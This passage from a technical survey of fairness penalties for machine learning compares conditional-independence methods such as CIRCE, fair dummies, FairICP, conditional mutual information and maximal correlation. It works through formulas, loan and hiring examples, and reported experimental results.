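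The network predicted the camera angle from photographs of 28 people's faces, and its output had to be independent of the lighting angle. CIRCE did slightly better than HSCIC at the best penalty weight, while GCM was numerically unstable.

In the image tasks, F is the outcome that the network predicts, so the criterion is equalized odds with a continuous outcome. These tasks are useful evidence for a setting that Xu and colleagues' experiments did not cover. But none of CIRCE's experiments involves a protected group or a decision about people, measures ΔCF, or includes DCFR. Lighting angle and horizontal position are also continuous and well spread out, whereas fairness data often contain a binary S and levels of F where one group is rare. CIRCE gives those levels particularly little weight.

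### Other kernel penalties

*Bridging Fairness Gaps* (Huang and Liu, 2024) proposes a penalty for equalized odds based on conditional distance covariance. Distance covariance is large when people whose predictions are far apart also tend to be far apart in S. The conditional version calculates it around each person in the batch, giving more weight to people with similar values of the conditioning variable, then averages the results. The penalty needs no separate regression and works for continuous attributes.

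For computational reasons, Huang and Liu multiply each result by the fourth power of the estimated density of the conditioning variable. This has a large effect when the conditioning variable is binary. If the kernel is narrow enough to separate the two outcomes, each outcome's contribution is proportional to the fifth power of its share of the population. About a quarter of the people in Adult are high earners, so the contribution from low earners is about 270 times as large. Men and women are also less evenly represented among high earners, and with that included, a gap among low earners counts more than 900 times as much as an equal gap among high earners. The penalty is still zero only under equalized odds, but it would do almost nothing during training to make the model treat male and female high earners alike. Any other positive weight would also give a penalty that is zero only under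 equalized odds, so a designer could choose a more even one.

Behnam and Wang, whose residual HSIC can penalize a fair model, combine three independence penalties using weights learned during training. If the sensitive attribute replaces their environment variable, the penalties correspond to equalized odds, demographic parity, and a criterion under which people with the same representation have the same outcome rates in every group. The weights concentrate on the condition that the representation violates least. This suits their goal of finding a model that works in new environments, such as another hospital. Used for fairness, the method would favor whichever criterion is easiest to satisfy on the data, which may not be the one that the law or the designer has reason to require.

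*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) sets a weaker goal for continuous attributes such as age. It penalizes only changes in the average prediction as the attribute varies, and estimates that average with a learned regression instead of kernel smoothing. As in HSCIC, the regression's target changes as the model trains.

*KINDER* uses a kernel method that lacks a conditioning variable. Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) convert Z into random Fourier features, which are random cosine functions that approximate a Gaussian kernel. They keep a running average of these features for each group, find the directions in which the averages differ, and remove those directions from every person's representation. The procedure needs neither an adversary nor a fairness term in the loss, and it doesn't require a new person's group once the directions are fixed.

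However, the target is plain independence. The fair lender approves 40% of men and 60% of women overall, because more women have high incomes. Removing all differences between men and women would also remove this 20-point gap. The lender would then have to ignore income or favour men over women with the same income.

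## Fair dummies and FairICP: comparing real with resampled sensitive attributes

If equalized odds holds, the joint distribution of Ŷ and S given Y equals the product of their separate distributions given Y. Methods based on Daudin's theorem avoid comparing these two distributions directly. Romano, Bates and Candès (2020), in *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes*, compare samples from each. The dataset contains samples from the joint distribution, and replacing each person's sensitive attribute with a random draw from the distribution of S given that person's Y produces samples from the product.

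### The resampling equivalence

For each person in the training set, the program draws a value S̃ from P(S | Y), the distribution of the sensitive attribute among people with the same outcome. It ignores the person's features and prediction. Romano and colleagues call S̃ a fair dummy, because Ŷ ⊥ S̃ | Y holds by construction, however unfair the model is. They prove that

$$\hat Y\perp S\mid Y\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad(\hat Y,S,Y)\overset{d}{=}(\hat Y,\tilde S,Y),$$

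where the symbol on the right means that the two triples have the same distribution.

If equalized odds holds, then for any values ŷ, s and y,

$$P(\hat y,s,y)=P(\hat y\mid y)\,P(S=s\mid y)\,P(y)=P(\hat y\mid y)\,P(\tilde S=s\mid y)\,P(y)=P(\hat Y=\hat y,\tilde S=s,Y=y).$$

The middle step holds because S and S̃ have the same distribution given Y, and the last holds because S̃ is independent of Ŷ given Y. Conversely, the resampled triple satisfies the conditional independence, so any triple with the same distribution does too.

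Suppose 100 people apply for loans. Of the 60 who would repay, 40 are men, and of the 40 who would default, 20 are men. The lender approves 80% of the men and 50% of the women who would repay, and 20% of everyone who would default. To resample, a program labels each repayer a man with probability 2/3 and each defaulter a man with probability 1/2. On average this gives:

| Would repay | Decision | Real men | Real women | Resampled men | Resampled women |
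|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Approved | 32 | 10 | 28 | 14 |
| Yes | Refused | 8 | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| No | Approved | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No | Refused | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The real and resampled counts differ only among the repayers, where the lender treats men and women differently. Counts from a single draw vary around these averages (the 28 has a standard deviation of about 3), so the program draws new copies throughout training.

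The total variation distance between the real and resampled triples is half the sum of the absolute differences, or 0.08. For a binary S, this distance is always twice the DCFR penalty with Y as the conditioning variable, which here is 0.6 × 2/3 × 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.04. Like the penalty, the distance gives little weight to levels of Y where one group is rare.

### The test behind the method

The idea comes from the conditional randomization test, which Candès and three co-authors introduced in *Panning for Gold* (2016) to check whether one variable matters once all the others are known. The test measures the variable's importance, then repeatedly replaces the variable's values with random draws from its distribution given the other variables and measures the importance again. If the importance measured on the real data stands out from the importance measured on the random draws, the variable matters.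 The test assumes that the statistician knows the distribution to draw from.

Romano and colleagues adapt it into a test of equalized odds for any finished model:

1. Split the test data in two. On one part, train a network to predict Ŷ from S and Y.
2. On the other part, compute the network's mean squared error t.
3. Replace S with a fresh copy S̃ and compute the error again. Repeat this K times.
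4. Report the p-value (1 + m)/(K + 1), where m is the number of copies with an error no larger than t.

If the model is unfair, the real attribute helps to predict Ŷ, so t is smaller than almost all the other errors and the p-value is small. (The preprint reverses the inequality in step 4.) If equalized odds holds, the p-value falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, provided the people are independent draws from one population and the copies come from the true P(S | Y). Drawing S̃ without regard to Y would make this a test of demographic parity.

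### The training loss

For training, Romano and colleagues need a differentiable distance between the real and resampled triples. They use a discriminator d, a network that receives a triple and outputs the probability that it is real. It minimizes

$$J_d=-\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\log d(\hat Y_i,S_i,Y_i)+\log\big(1-d(\hat Y_i,\tilde S_i,Y_i)\big)\Big],$$

while the predictor minimizes

$$J_f=\frac{1-\lambda}{n}\sum_i\ell(Y_i,\hat Y_i)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i\Big[\log d(\hat Y_i,\tilde S_i,Y_i)+\log\big(1-d(\hat Y_i,S_i,Y_i)\big)\Big]+\lambda\gamma\,\big\|\mathrm{cov}(\hat Y,S)-\mathrm{cov}(\hat Y,\tilde S)\big\|^2.$$

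Here ℓ is the ordinary prediction loss, λ lies between 0 and 1, and γ sets the weight of the covariance term. The middle term is the discriminator's loss with the labels exchanged, so it is small when the discriminator classifies copies as real and real triples as copies. Each round of training draws new copies, then takes 40 to 80 gradient steps on the discriminator and the same number on the predictor. DCFR's adversary, by contrast, takes up to ten steps for each step of the encoder. Taking 40 to 80 predictor steps against a fixed discriminator risks the overshooting described earlier for LAFTR.

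If the triples match, the discriminator does best by always outputting 1/2, which gives a loss of log 4, or about 1.386. In the loan example, its best possible loss is 1.373. A 30-point gap among repayers therefore changes the loss by only 1%, which is easy to miss in a small batch.

Romano and colleagues add the covariance term because adversarial training requires delicate tuning. In the population,

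$$\mathrm{cov}(\hat Y,S)-\mathrm{cov}(\hat Y,\tilde S)=E\big[\mathrm{cov}(\hat Y,S\mid Y)\big],$$

which is the quantity behind GCM. In the loan example, the covariance between approval and being a man is 0.06. Resampling leaves 0.02 of it, because men are more likely to repay, and the other 0.04 violates equalized odds. Like GCM, this term misses gaps that cancel, so the discriminator still has to find those.

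Any other measure of the distance between two samples could replace the discriminator. Romano and colleagues mention the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the distance between the average kernel features of two samples. With a product of kernels, the average features of the real triple are E[φ(Ŷ) ⊗ φ(Y) ⊗ φ(S)]. Those of the resampled triple are E[φ(Ŷ) ⊗ φ(Y) ⊗ μ_{S|Y}(Y)], because S̃ is a fresh draw given Y. Their difference is the CIRCE operator with Y as the conditioning variable. CIRCE therefore compares real with resampled attributes by averaging over all possible copies instead of drawing any.

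Errors in the estimated P(S | Y) affect the two fairness terms differently. The best discriminator, like DCFR's adversary, can exploit them without using Ŷ, so they give a fair predictor no gradient. In the covariance term, as in CIRCE, they can push a fair predictor to depend less on Y, which reduces accuracy.

### How fair dummies performed

Romano and colleagues first tried the method on synthetic data, with 90% of people in one group and 10% in the other. Each person has two features. The outcome is three times the second feature plus noise for the majority, and three times the first feature plus noise for the minority. An ordinary linear regression mostly fits the majority. Its root mean squared error is 1.79 for the majority and 5.48 for the minority, and the test gives a p-value of 0.001. With the penalty, the errors are 3.41 and 3.31, and the p-value is 0.476.

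The overall error rises from 2.40 to 3.40, but fairness accounts for only part of the increase. A linear model satisfies equalized odds on these data only if it gives both features the same weight, and the best such model has an error of about 3.02 in both groups. The rest of the increase must come from the penalty or its training.

The experiments on real data used three datasets, each with one binary sensitive attribute:

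- a US survey of 15,656 people, where the task is to predict their use of medical services and S is race;
- 1,994 US communities, where the task is to predict violent crime and S indicates whether more than 10% of residents are African American;
- 12,958 nursery school applications, where the task is to predict one of four rankings and S is the family's financial standing.

The baselines were adversarial debiasing, a penalty based on maximal correlation, and models with no fairness term. Over 20 random splits, the models without a fairness term had small p-values, while the fair models had p-values spread between 0 and 1. The exception was a linear model with adversarial debiasing on the nursery data. Fair dummies predicted slightly better than the other two fairness methods on the survey and crime data, and had the lowest error on the nursery data among the methods that passed the test.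 The paper shows these results only as plots.

A high p-value is weak evidence of fairness, especially on the crime data, where the test set has only about 400 communities. Romano and colleagues also tuned each method once on the whole dataset, partly by how well it did on their own test, and acknowledge that this makes the results somewhat optimistic.

### Several sensitive attributes at once

With a single binary S, the designer only has to estimate one proportion for each value of Y. If S includes race, sex and age, the program must draw all three together. Drawing them separately would lose the correlations between them, and the discriminator could distinguish the copies from real data by their unusual combinations. But the joint distribution is hard to estimate. Each added categorical attribute multiplies the number of combinations, leaving fewer people in each. Continuous attributes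 require estimating a density in several dimensions.

Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, reorder the observed values instead of drawing new ones. Each person receives somebody else's complete set of attributes, so every combination is real. If q(s | y) is the density of the attributes given the outcome, a permutation π has probability

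$$P(\pi)\;\propto\;\prod_i q\big(s_{\pi(i)}\mid y_i\big).$$

When the estimate of q is wrong, the worst-case increase in false positives is no larger than with fresh draws, but the designer still needs that estimate.

Lai and Guan (2025), in *FairICP*, remove this need with Bayes' rule, which gives

$$\prod_i q\big(s_{\pi(i)}\mid y_i\big)=\prod_i\frac{q\big(y_i\mid s_{\pi(i)}\big)\,q\big(s_{\pi(i)}\big)}{q(y_i)}.$$

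Every permutation uses the same attributes and the same outcomes, so the factors q(s) and q(y) have the same product for all of them and cancel. Only q(y | s) remains. Since the outcome is usually a single number, a designer can estimate this with an ordinary regression or classifier, however many attributes S contains. Lai and Guan call the method inverse conditional permutation. FairICP uses it as follows:

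1. Estimate q(y | s), with a classifier if Y is categorical or a neural density model if it is continuous.
2. Divide everybody into random pairs. In each pair, swap the two people's attributes with odds of

$$\frac{q(y_i\mid s_j)\,q(y_j\mid s_i)}{q(y_i\mid s_i)\,q(y_j\mid s_j)}$$

   to 1. Repeat this with new pairs for a set number of rounds.
3. Train the discriminator for several steps to tell the real triples from the permuted ones.
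4. Train the predictor for the same number of steps on its prediction loss minus the weighted loss of the discriminator. Then return to step 2.

In the loan example, two thirds of the men and half of the women would repay. For a man who would repay and a woman who would default, the odds of a swap are (1/2 × 1/3)/(2/3 × 1/2), or 1 to 2. The original formula uses the share of men among repayers (2/3) and among defaulters (1/2), and gives (1/3 × 1/2)/(2/3 × 1/2), which is also 1 to 2.

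Lai and Guan prove that, if q(y | s) is correct, the permuted attributes have the same distribution as the real ones, given the outcomes and the collection of observed attributes. Equalized odds therefore makes the real and permuted triples match in distribution. The converse is only approximate in a finite sample, because a permutation sometimes gives a person their own attributes. With only one person, the triples always match. In an earlier version of the paper, they prove that matching triples imply equalized odds as the sample grows, if the logarithm of the number of attributes grows more slowly than the sample.

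### FairICP against fair dummies

Lai and Guan first compared the quality of the permutations on simulated data, with 200 people and up to 110 attributes. As the number of attributes grew, their inverse method stayed much closer to the ideal permutations than the original method did. However, the simulation favours the inverse method, because they fitted a normal distribution to Y given S for that method and to S given Y for the original. The data were simulated so that the first model is correct, while the second is wrong because the attributes are skewed. The inverse method also did better when both methods used the same flexible density model.

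They then trained predictors on 500 simulated people with one, five or ten sensitive attributes. FairICP performed almost as well as a version that used the true q(y | s), and its advantage over fair dummies grew with the number of attributes.

On real data, they measured unfairness with the kernel partial correlation (KPC), which is 0 under equalized odds and 1 when S and Y together determine the prediction. They chose penalty weights that gave the methods similar KPC values, then compared their losses over 100 random splits. The loss is the squared error on the crime dataset and the error rate on the others.

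| Data | Sensitive attributes | No penalty: loss, KPC | FairICP: loss, KPC | Fair dummies: loss, KPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Share of one minority | 0.340, 0.130 | 0.386, 0.016 | 0.402, 0.023 |
| Crime | Shares of three minorities | 0.340, 0.259 | 0.418, 0.054 | 0.621, 0.058 |
| ACSIncome | Sex, race, age | 0.210, 0.073 | 0.215, 0.025 | Not tested |
| Adult | Sex, race | 0.155, 0.042 | 0.159, 0.010 | 0.161, 0.011 |
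| COMPAS | Sex, race | 0.336, 0.046 | 0.402, 0.008 | 0.417, 0.008 |

The strongest evidence for FairICP comes from the crime data with three minorities, which have the continuous outcome and several continuous sensitive attributes it was designed for. At about the same KPC, fair dummies added 0.281 to the squared error, while FairICP added only 0.078. A maximal-correlation penalty did almost as badly as fair dummies, with a loss of 0.596.

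The results on Adult and COMPAS provide little evidence about the two ways of making copies. Two binary attributes have only four combinations, so fair dummies can draw from their observed frequencies. Both methods should therefore produce copies with almost the same distribution, and their losses differ by less than one standard deviation across splits. On COMPAS, an existing method for binary classification with categorical attributes had a slightly lower loss than FairICP (0.400) and a lower KPC (0.002).

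KPC also exaggerates the improvement, because it behaves like a squared correlation. On Adult, FairICP reduced KPC by about three quarters. Lai and Guan also add up the absolute differences between each group's rate of favourable predictions and the overall rate among people with the same outcome. That sum fell by only half, from 0.431 to 0.212.

The FairICP paper leaves fair dummies out of its ACSIncome comparison because the distribution of sex, race and age given income is not straightforward to estimate. But income in that dataset has only two levels, above and below $50,000, so there is no need to estimate the distribution. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, when the conditioning variable is discrete, one can shuffle the values among people at the same level. Here that means shuffling each person's sex, race and age together, among the high earners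 and separately among the low earners. The same method works for Adult and COMPAS, so FairICP needs its inverse estimate only for the crime data. A comparison with simple shuffling would have shown whether the estimate does any harm on the other three datasets.

### Conditioning on F instead of Y

The proof of the resampling equivalence works for any conditioning variable. For conditional parity, the discriminator compares (Ŷ, S, F) with (Ŷ, S̃, F), where S̃ is drawn from P(S | F). Z replaces Ŷ when the goal is to protect a representation. Neither paper reports such an experiment.

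If F has a few levels with many people in each, shuffling the sensitive attributes within levels is enough. The lender from the earlier example approves half of the men and half of the women but favours men by 20 points at every income. Shuffling sex among all applicants leaves both approval rates at 50%, so the discriminator detects no difference. Shuffling only among high-income applicants changes their approval rates from 80% for men and 60% for women to about 63% for both, which reveals the preference. The program can shuffle within levels across the whole dataset before it forms mini-batches, so a batch doesn't need to contain men and women at the same level. But a person who is alone at a level always gets their own attributes back, so shuffling can't reveal a disparity there.

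If F is continuous or has many sparse levels, the designer needs a model to resample S. When S is binary, this can be the same auxiliary regression for P(S = 1 | F) that DCFR uses, and fair dummies can draw from it directly. FairICP would need the distribution of F given S. That is easy to estimate if F is income alone, but if F combines income, education and experience, it requires the density estimation that FairICP was meant to avoid. FairICP's inverse method therefore helps when S is more complex than F.

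When S and F both have many components, a designer could estimate the swapping odds without modelling either distribution, because the odds depend only on the ratio q(s, f)/(q(s)q(f)). The designer can estimate this ratio by training a classifier to distinguish real pairs of S and F from pairs that combine one person's S with another person's F.

Romano and colleagues also suggest adapting their method to calibration, which requires Y ⊥ S | Ŷ. The conditioning variable is then the prediction, so the designer would have to re-estimate P(S | Ŷ) each time the model changes.

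## Conditional mutual information and maximal correlation as penalties

Fair dummies and FairICP train their discriminators with log loss, which is −ln q when the network assigns probability q to the true outcome. The same loss can train a network for a more direct task, predicting S from Z and F. The lowest possible loss on that task gives the conditional mutual information, and this approach needs neither resampled attributes nor an estimate of P(S | F).

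### What Z adds to F

The entropy H(S) measures how uncertain S is. For a binary S with P(S=1) = p, it is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0.693 for a fair coin and zero for a certainty. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.) H(S | F) is the average entropy that remains once F is known. Conditional mutual information is the further reduction from also knowing Z:

$$I(S;Z\mid F)=H(S\mid F)-H(S\mid Z,F)=E\big[D_{KL}\big(P(S\mid Z,F)\,\|\,P(S\mid F)\big)\big].$$

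The Kullback-Leibler divergence D_KL(P‖Q) is the average of ln(P/Q) under P. It is never negative, and it is zero only if P and Q are equal. So I(S;Z | F) is zero exactly when P(S | Z,F) equals P(S | F) almost everywhere, which is the definition of Z ⊥ S | F.

For the lender who favours men by 20 points at every income, H(S | F) is 0.495 nats. Conditioning on the loan decision lowers this to 0.481, so the conditional mutual information is 0.014 nats.

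### Log loss estimates it

Suppose an adversary sees Z and F and gives probability q(s | Z,F) to each value of S. Its expected log loss is

$$E[-\ln q(S\mid Z,F)]=H(S\mid Z,F)+E\big[D_{KL}\big(P(S\mid Z,F)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid Z,F)\big)\big].$$

The second term is zero if the adversary's probabilities are correct and positive otherwise. Therefore

$$I(S;Z\mid F)=H(S\mid F)-\min_q E[-\ln q(S\mid Z,F)].$$

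The encoder cannot change H(S | F), so maximizing the best adversary's loss is equivalent to minimizing the conditional mutual information. To calculate the conditional mutual information itself, a designer can estimate H(S | F) with a second classifier that sees only F. The formula also holds when S represents five ethnic groups, because the adversary then outputs a probability for each group.

*FR-Train* (Roh et al., 2020) proves this identity for demographic parity and for equalized odds, with Y as the conditioning variable in the latter. It presents the identity as an interpretation of adversarial debiasing (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), in which an adversary guesses S from the prediction, and also from Y if the goal is equalized odds. Adversarial debiasing also removes the part of the predictor's gradient that would help the adversary. *FR-Train* omits this step because it made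 training less stable in the paper's experiments.

An imperfect adversary has a higher loss than the best one, so it underestimates the dependence. In the lender example, the lender's entire preference for men lowers the best loss by only 3%, so an adversary whose loss is 3% above the optimum would miss it.

Log loss fixes one problem with DCFR's absolute error. If the adversary's output comes from a sigmoid, the gradient of the log loss with respect to the sigmoid's input is the predicted probability minus the true label. An adversary that gives a woman a 99% probability of being a man gets a gradient of 0.99, compared with about 0.01 under the absolute error, so it can quickly correct its predictions after the encoder overshoots. The encoder's gradient can still vanish, as it can with the squared error.

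FR-Train is mainly meant to keep training fair and accurate when someone has tampered with the labels, but its appendix also tests equalized odds on clean data. The fairness scores below are apparently ratios of the two groups' favourable-prediction rates among people with the same outcome, where 1 is perfect fairness.

| Data | Method | Ratio, Y = 0 | Ratio, Y = 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
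| Synthetic | Logistic regression | 0.351 | 0.804 | 88.5% |
| Synthetic | FR-Train | 0.888 | 0.936 | 86.5% |
| COMPAS | Logistic regression | 0.427 | 0.557 | 67.4% |
| COMPAS | FR-Train | 0.718 | 0.959 | 62.8% |
| Adult | Logistic regression | 0.286 | 0.909 | 84.8% |
| Adult | FR-Train | 0.503 | 0.917 | 84.2% |

On Adult, the method reduced accuracy only slightly, but one sex still had about twice the other's false positive rate. Roh and colleagues report only one setting for each dataset, so it is unclear whether a heavier penalty would have closed the gap.

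### A bound on DCFR's penalty

DCFR's penalty is half the average amount by which Z shifts the estimated probability that a person is a man. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, bounds such shifts: the total variation distance between two distributions is at most √(D_KL/2). For a binary S, that distance is simply the difference between the two probabilities of S = 1, so

$$L_{\text{fair}}=\tfrac12E\big|P(S=1\mid Z,F)-p(F)\big|\;\le\;\tfrac12E\sqrt{\tfrac{D_{KL}}{2}}\;\le\;\tfrac12\sqrt{\tfrac{I(S;Z\mid F)}{2}}=\sqrt{\frac{I(S;Z\mid F)}{8}}.$$

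The last inequality holds because the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average. For the lender, L_fair is 0.032 and the bound is 0.042.

A small conditional mutual information therefore guarantees a small DCFR penalty, but the guarantee for ΔCF weakens in the same way when one group is rare. If the smaller group makes up at least a fraction m of every level, ΔCF is at most √(I/8)/(m(1 − m)).

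For a yes-or-no decision with a small gap and an average approval rate r, each level contributes about

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\text{gap}^2}{2\,r(1-r)}.$$

The gap is squared, as it is in DCFR's squared-error loss, and the two penalties distribute their weight in almost the same way. In the interview example, construction accounts for 76% of both the conditional mutual information and the squared-error penalty's excess.

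### When the legitimate feature is itself biased

Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, object that conditional mutual information can mark a fair model as unfair. In their example, a firm hires programmers. Let S be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let ability U be 1 or 0 with equal probability, independently of sex. The legitimate feature F is a coding test score, but the test gives men an undeserved extra point, so F = S + U. The firm has another feature that reveals U, and it hires exactly the people with U = 1. It therefore hires half of the men and half of the women, and sex does not influence any hiring decision.

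Everybody with a score of 0 is a woman and everybody with a score of 2 is a man. A score of 1 could belong to an able woman or a less able man. The firm hires all of these women and none of these men, so at that score the decision reveals a person's sex. The conditional mutual information is half of ln 2, or 0.347 nats. A firm that hired every man and no women would have the same value, because its decisions also reveal the sex of everyone with a score of 1.

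Training against this penalty could make the fair firm discriminate. To satisfy conditional parity, it would have to hire the same share q of the men and of the women who scored 1. If it hires everyone who scored 2 and nobody who scored 0, it hires a share (1 + q)/2 of men and q/2 of women. Men's hiring rate is then 50 percentage points higher than women's, whatever q is.

The objection applies equally to DCFR, CIRCE and every other penalty that is zero exactly when conditional independence holds, because the problem is with F. Two people with the same score differ in the respect that matters, because the test added a point for one of them.

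Dutta and colleagues separate the two firms with *partial information decomposition*. It splits I(S;Ŷ | F) into unique information about S, which Ŷ carries and F does not, and synergistic information, which appears only when Ŷ and F are combined. The unique part is

$$\mathrm{Uni}(S:\hat Y\mid F)=\min_Q I_Q(S;\hat Y\mid F),$$

where Q ranges over all joint distributions that keep the true distribution of S with Ŷ and of S with F. It is zero for the firm that hires on ability and 0.347 for the firm that hires only men.

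Unique information cannot exceed I(S;Ŷ), however, so it is zero whenever the decision is independent of sex overall. It would therefore be zero for the lender who approves half of the men and half of the women, despite the 20-point gap at every income. Dutta and colleagues make the same point with a job advertisement shown only to men with high test scores and women with low ones.

Their preferred measure handles both kinds of case, but it requires a causal model with its hidden factors. It divides those factors into two sets, U_a and U_b, in every possible way and takes the smallest value of

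$$\mathrm{Uni}\big((S,U_a):(\hat Y,U_b)\mid F\big).$$

They list six properties that such a measure should have, and prove that no measure computed from the observed data alone can have all six. One is that accepting another feature as legitimate should never increase the measured discrimination. Conditional mutual information lacks this property, since for the lender it rises from zero to 0.014 when conditioned on income. But that rise reveals the lender's preference, so a designer who suspects offsetting biases may not want this property.

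### Two divergences for image representations

Hwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Enforcing Conditional Independence for Fair Representation Learning and Causal Image Generation*, train discriminators on a different condition, which they credit to Ahuja and co-authors. Like fair dummies, it compares real data with resampled data, but the program resamples the representation instead of the sensitive attribute. It draws Z′ from some distribution q(z | y) that ignores S. Then Z ⊥ S | Y holds exactly when

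$$JS\big(p(z,y),\,p(y)q(z\mid y)\big)=JS\big(p(s,z,y),\,p(s,y)q(z\mid y)\big).$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded, symmetric variant of D_KL that can be computed from a discriminator's lowest achievable log loss. The left side measures how well a discriminator can tell real representations from resampled ones when it sees Y, and the right side measures how well it can when it also sees S. The ratio of real to resampled density on the right is the ratio on the left multiplied by P(s | z,y)/P(s | y). Seeing S doesn't help the discriminator only if this factor is always 1, which means that Z and S are conditionally independent given Y.

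The sampler only has to cover the values that Z can take. It does not have to be accurate, because an error in q affects both sides. If D_KL replaced JS, the right side minus the left would be exactly I(S;Z | Y) for any such sampler. Fair dummies, by contrast, require a correct P(S | Y). With a continuous F, a program could in principle shuffle Z across the whole batch, ignoring F, without having to regress S on F or find people with matching values of F.

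Hwa and colleagues use a sampler that keeps up with the changing encoder:

1. For each image, draw Z′ at random from the representations of images with the same label in the current batch.
2. Train one discriminator to tell (Z, Y) from (Z′, Y), and another to tell (S, Z, Y) from (S, Z′, Y).
3. Train the encoder on its prediction loss plus λ times the squared difference between the two discriminators' losses.

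The first test used synthetic images with four bright spots. The label determines the intensity range of both diagonal pairs of spots, and the intensity of one pair is the sensitive attribute. A fair network should predict the label from the other pair.

| Penalty | Balanced accuracy | Squared distance correlation with S |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.432 |
| Ordinary regularization of Z | 0.80 | 0.382 |
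| Two divergences, on Ŷ | 0.87 | 0.298 |
| Two divergences, on Z | 0.84 | 0.055 |

Penalizing Z removed far more of the dependence than penalizing Ŷ, but it lowered accuracy by three points and training became unstable at large λ. The distance correlation must have been measured among images with the same label, since even a perfectly fair representation that predicts Y would be correlated with S across all images. The paper gives 0.83 as the best accuracy a fair network can reach, but its stated intensity ranges, 1 to 4 for one label and 3 to 7 for the other, imply 0.875. Changing the second range to 3 to 6 would give 0.83. If the stated ranges are right, the fairer network lost slightly more accuracy than fairness required.

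### Maximal correlation

When S is continuous, an adversary with log loss must output a probability density, which is harder to learn than a few probabilities. For example, *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki, 2022) studies car insurance premiums that should not depend on a driver's age beyond what the actual cost of claims explains. Premium, age and cost are all continuous.

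The Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi (HGR) maximal correlation avoids densities in its definition. It is the highest ordinary correlation that any transformations of two variables can reach:

$$\mathrm{HGR}(Z,S)=\max_{g,h}\;\mathrm{corr}\big(g(Z),h(S)\big).$$

The HGR maximal correlation between Z and S is zero exactly when they are independent, and 1 if some non-constant function of Z always equals a function of S. For two jointly normal variables, it is the absolute value of their ordinary correlation. A standard normal variable and its cosine have an ordinary correlation of zero but a maximal correlation of 1. *Rényi Fair Inference* (2019) proposes HGR as a penalty for several group fairness criteria because ordinary correlation misses such nonlinear dependence.

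The conditional form requires both functions to have mean 0 and variance 1 at each value of F:

$$\mathrm{HGR}(Z,S\mid F)=\max_{g,h}\;E[g(Z,F)\,h(S,F)\mid F].$$

These are the centred functions of Daudin's theorem, with a limit on their variance. The result is a number for each value of F, and a penalty can average them. For a yes-or-no decision and a binary S, the value at one level is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\text{gap}}{\sqrt{r(1-r)}},$$

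so a rare group loses less weight than in DCFR. In the interview example, construction has an HGR of 0.18 and office work 0.10. Construction therefore accounts for 64% of the average, compared with 43% of L_fair.

### From densities to networks

Searching over all functions is not a practical training step. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, penalize an upper bound instead. They start from a theorem that Hans Witsenhausen published in 1975. For discrete variables, it concerns the matrix with entries P(z,s)/√(P(z)P(s)). The largest singular value of this matrix is always 1, which corresponds to constant functions, and the second largest is HGR. The squares of all the singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries, so

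$$\mathrm{HGR}^2\;\le\;\chi^2=\sum_{z,s}\frac{P(z,s)^2}{P(z)P(s)}-1.$$

The right side is the chi-squared divergence between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals. If S is binary, the matrix has only two singular values, so the bound is exact. For two normal variables with correlation ρ, χ² is ρ²/(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.9, χ² is 4.26, far above the squared HGR of 0.81, but at ρ = 0.1, χ² is 0.0101 and the squared HGR is 0.0100. The bound is therefore tight near independence, where training should end up.

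For continuous variables, the program smooths the points in a mini-batch into an estimated density, evaluates it on a grid and computes χ² from the result. Every step is differentiable. A lender can use exact ages or incomes instead of bands. Mary and colleagues consider this a main advantage because it removes jumps at arbitrary thresholds. But density estimates get worse quickly as dimensions are added, so the method suits a single prediction much better than a representation Z with 60 units. A continuous F adds another dimension.

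*Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (2019) replaces the density estimate with two adversarial networks, one for g and one for h. It standardizes their outputs to mean 0 and variance 1 over the batch. Gradient steps on the two networks raise the average product of these outputs, and gradient steps on the predictor lower it. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (2020) applies a similar neural estimate to representations, again with a continuous S. The networks can accept a Z with many dimensions, but any pair of functions gives only a lower bound on HGR, so the penalty again depends on how well the adversary is trained.

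Conditioning on a continuous F is harder. The program would have to standardize the outputs given F, which requires a regression that changes whenever either network changes. When F has only a few levels, the averages within each level are enough.

Results for this family are mixed. Mary and colleagues report that their method compares favourably with others on binary attributes, but in Lai and Guan's test on the crime data with three minority shares, a maximal-correlation penalty lost much more accuracy than FairICP.

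### Why it is hard to estimate, and a replacement

Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, object that nobody knows how to estimate HGR accurately when S is continuous. One cause is the requirement that both functions have variance 1, which lets a tiny group of people dominate. Suppose a model gives a special score to everyone over 95 and to nobody else, and otherwise ignores age. If one person in a thousand is that old, HGR is 1, its maximum, although the mutual information is only 0.008 nats. In a batch where every person has a different age and a different prediction, g and h can both pick out the same person, which makes their sample correlation 1 even if age and prediction are independent. Estimators avoid this only by smoothing the densities or limiting the networks, and the estimate then depends on how much they smooth or limit.

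The replacement averages a distance over the values of S. For each age s, it compares the distribution of representations at that age with the distribution for everybody:

$$\mathrm{EIPM}(Z;S)=E_S\Big[\sup_{v\in\mathcal V}\big|E[v(Z)\mid S]-E[v(Z)]\big|\Big].$$

The quantity inside the brackets is an integral probability metric (IPM), the largest difference in average over all test functions in the class 𝒱. If 𝒱 contains all functions with values between 0 and 1 and S is binary, EIPM is exactly twice DCFR's penalty with no conditioning variable. EIPM therefore extends the same idea to a continuous S. Because the test functions are bounded, one person in a thousand can no longer push the penalty to its maximum.

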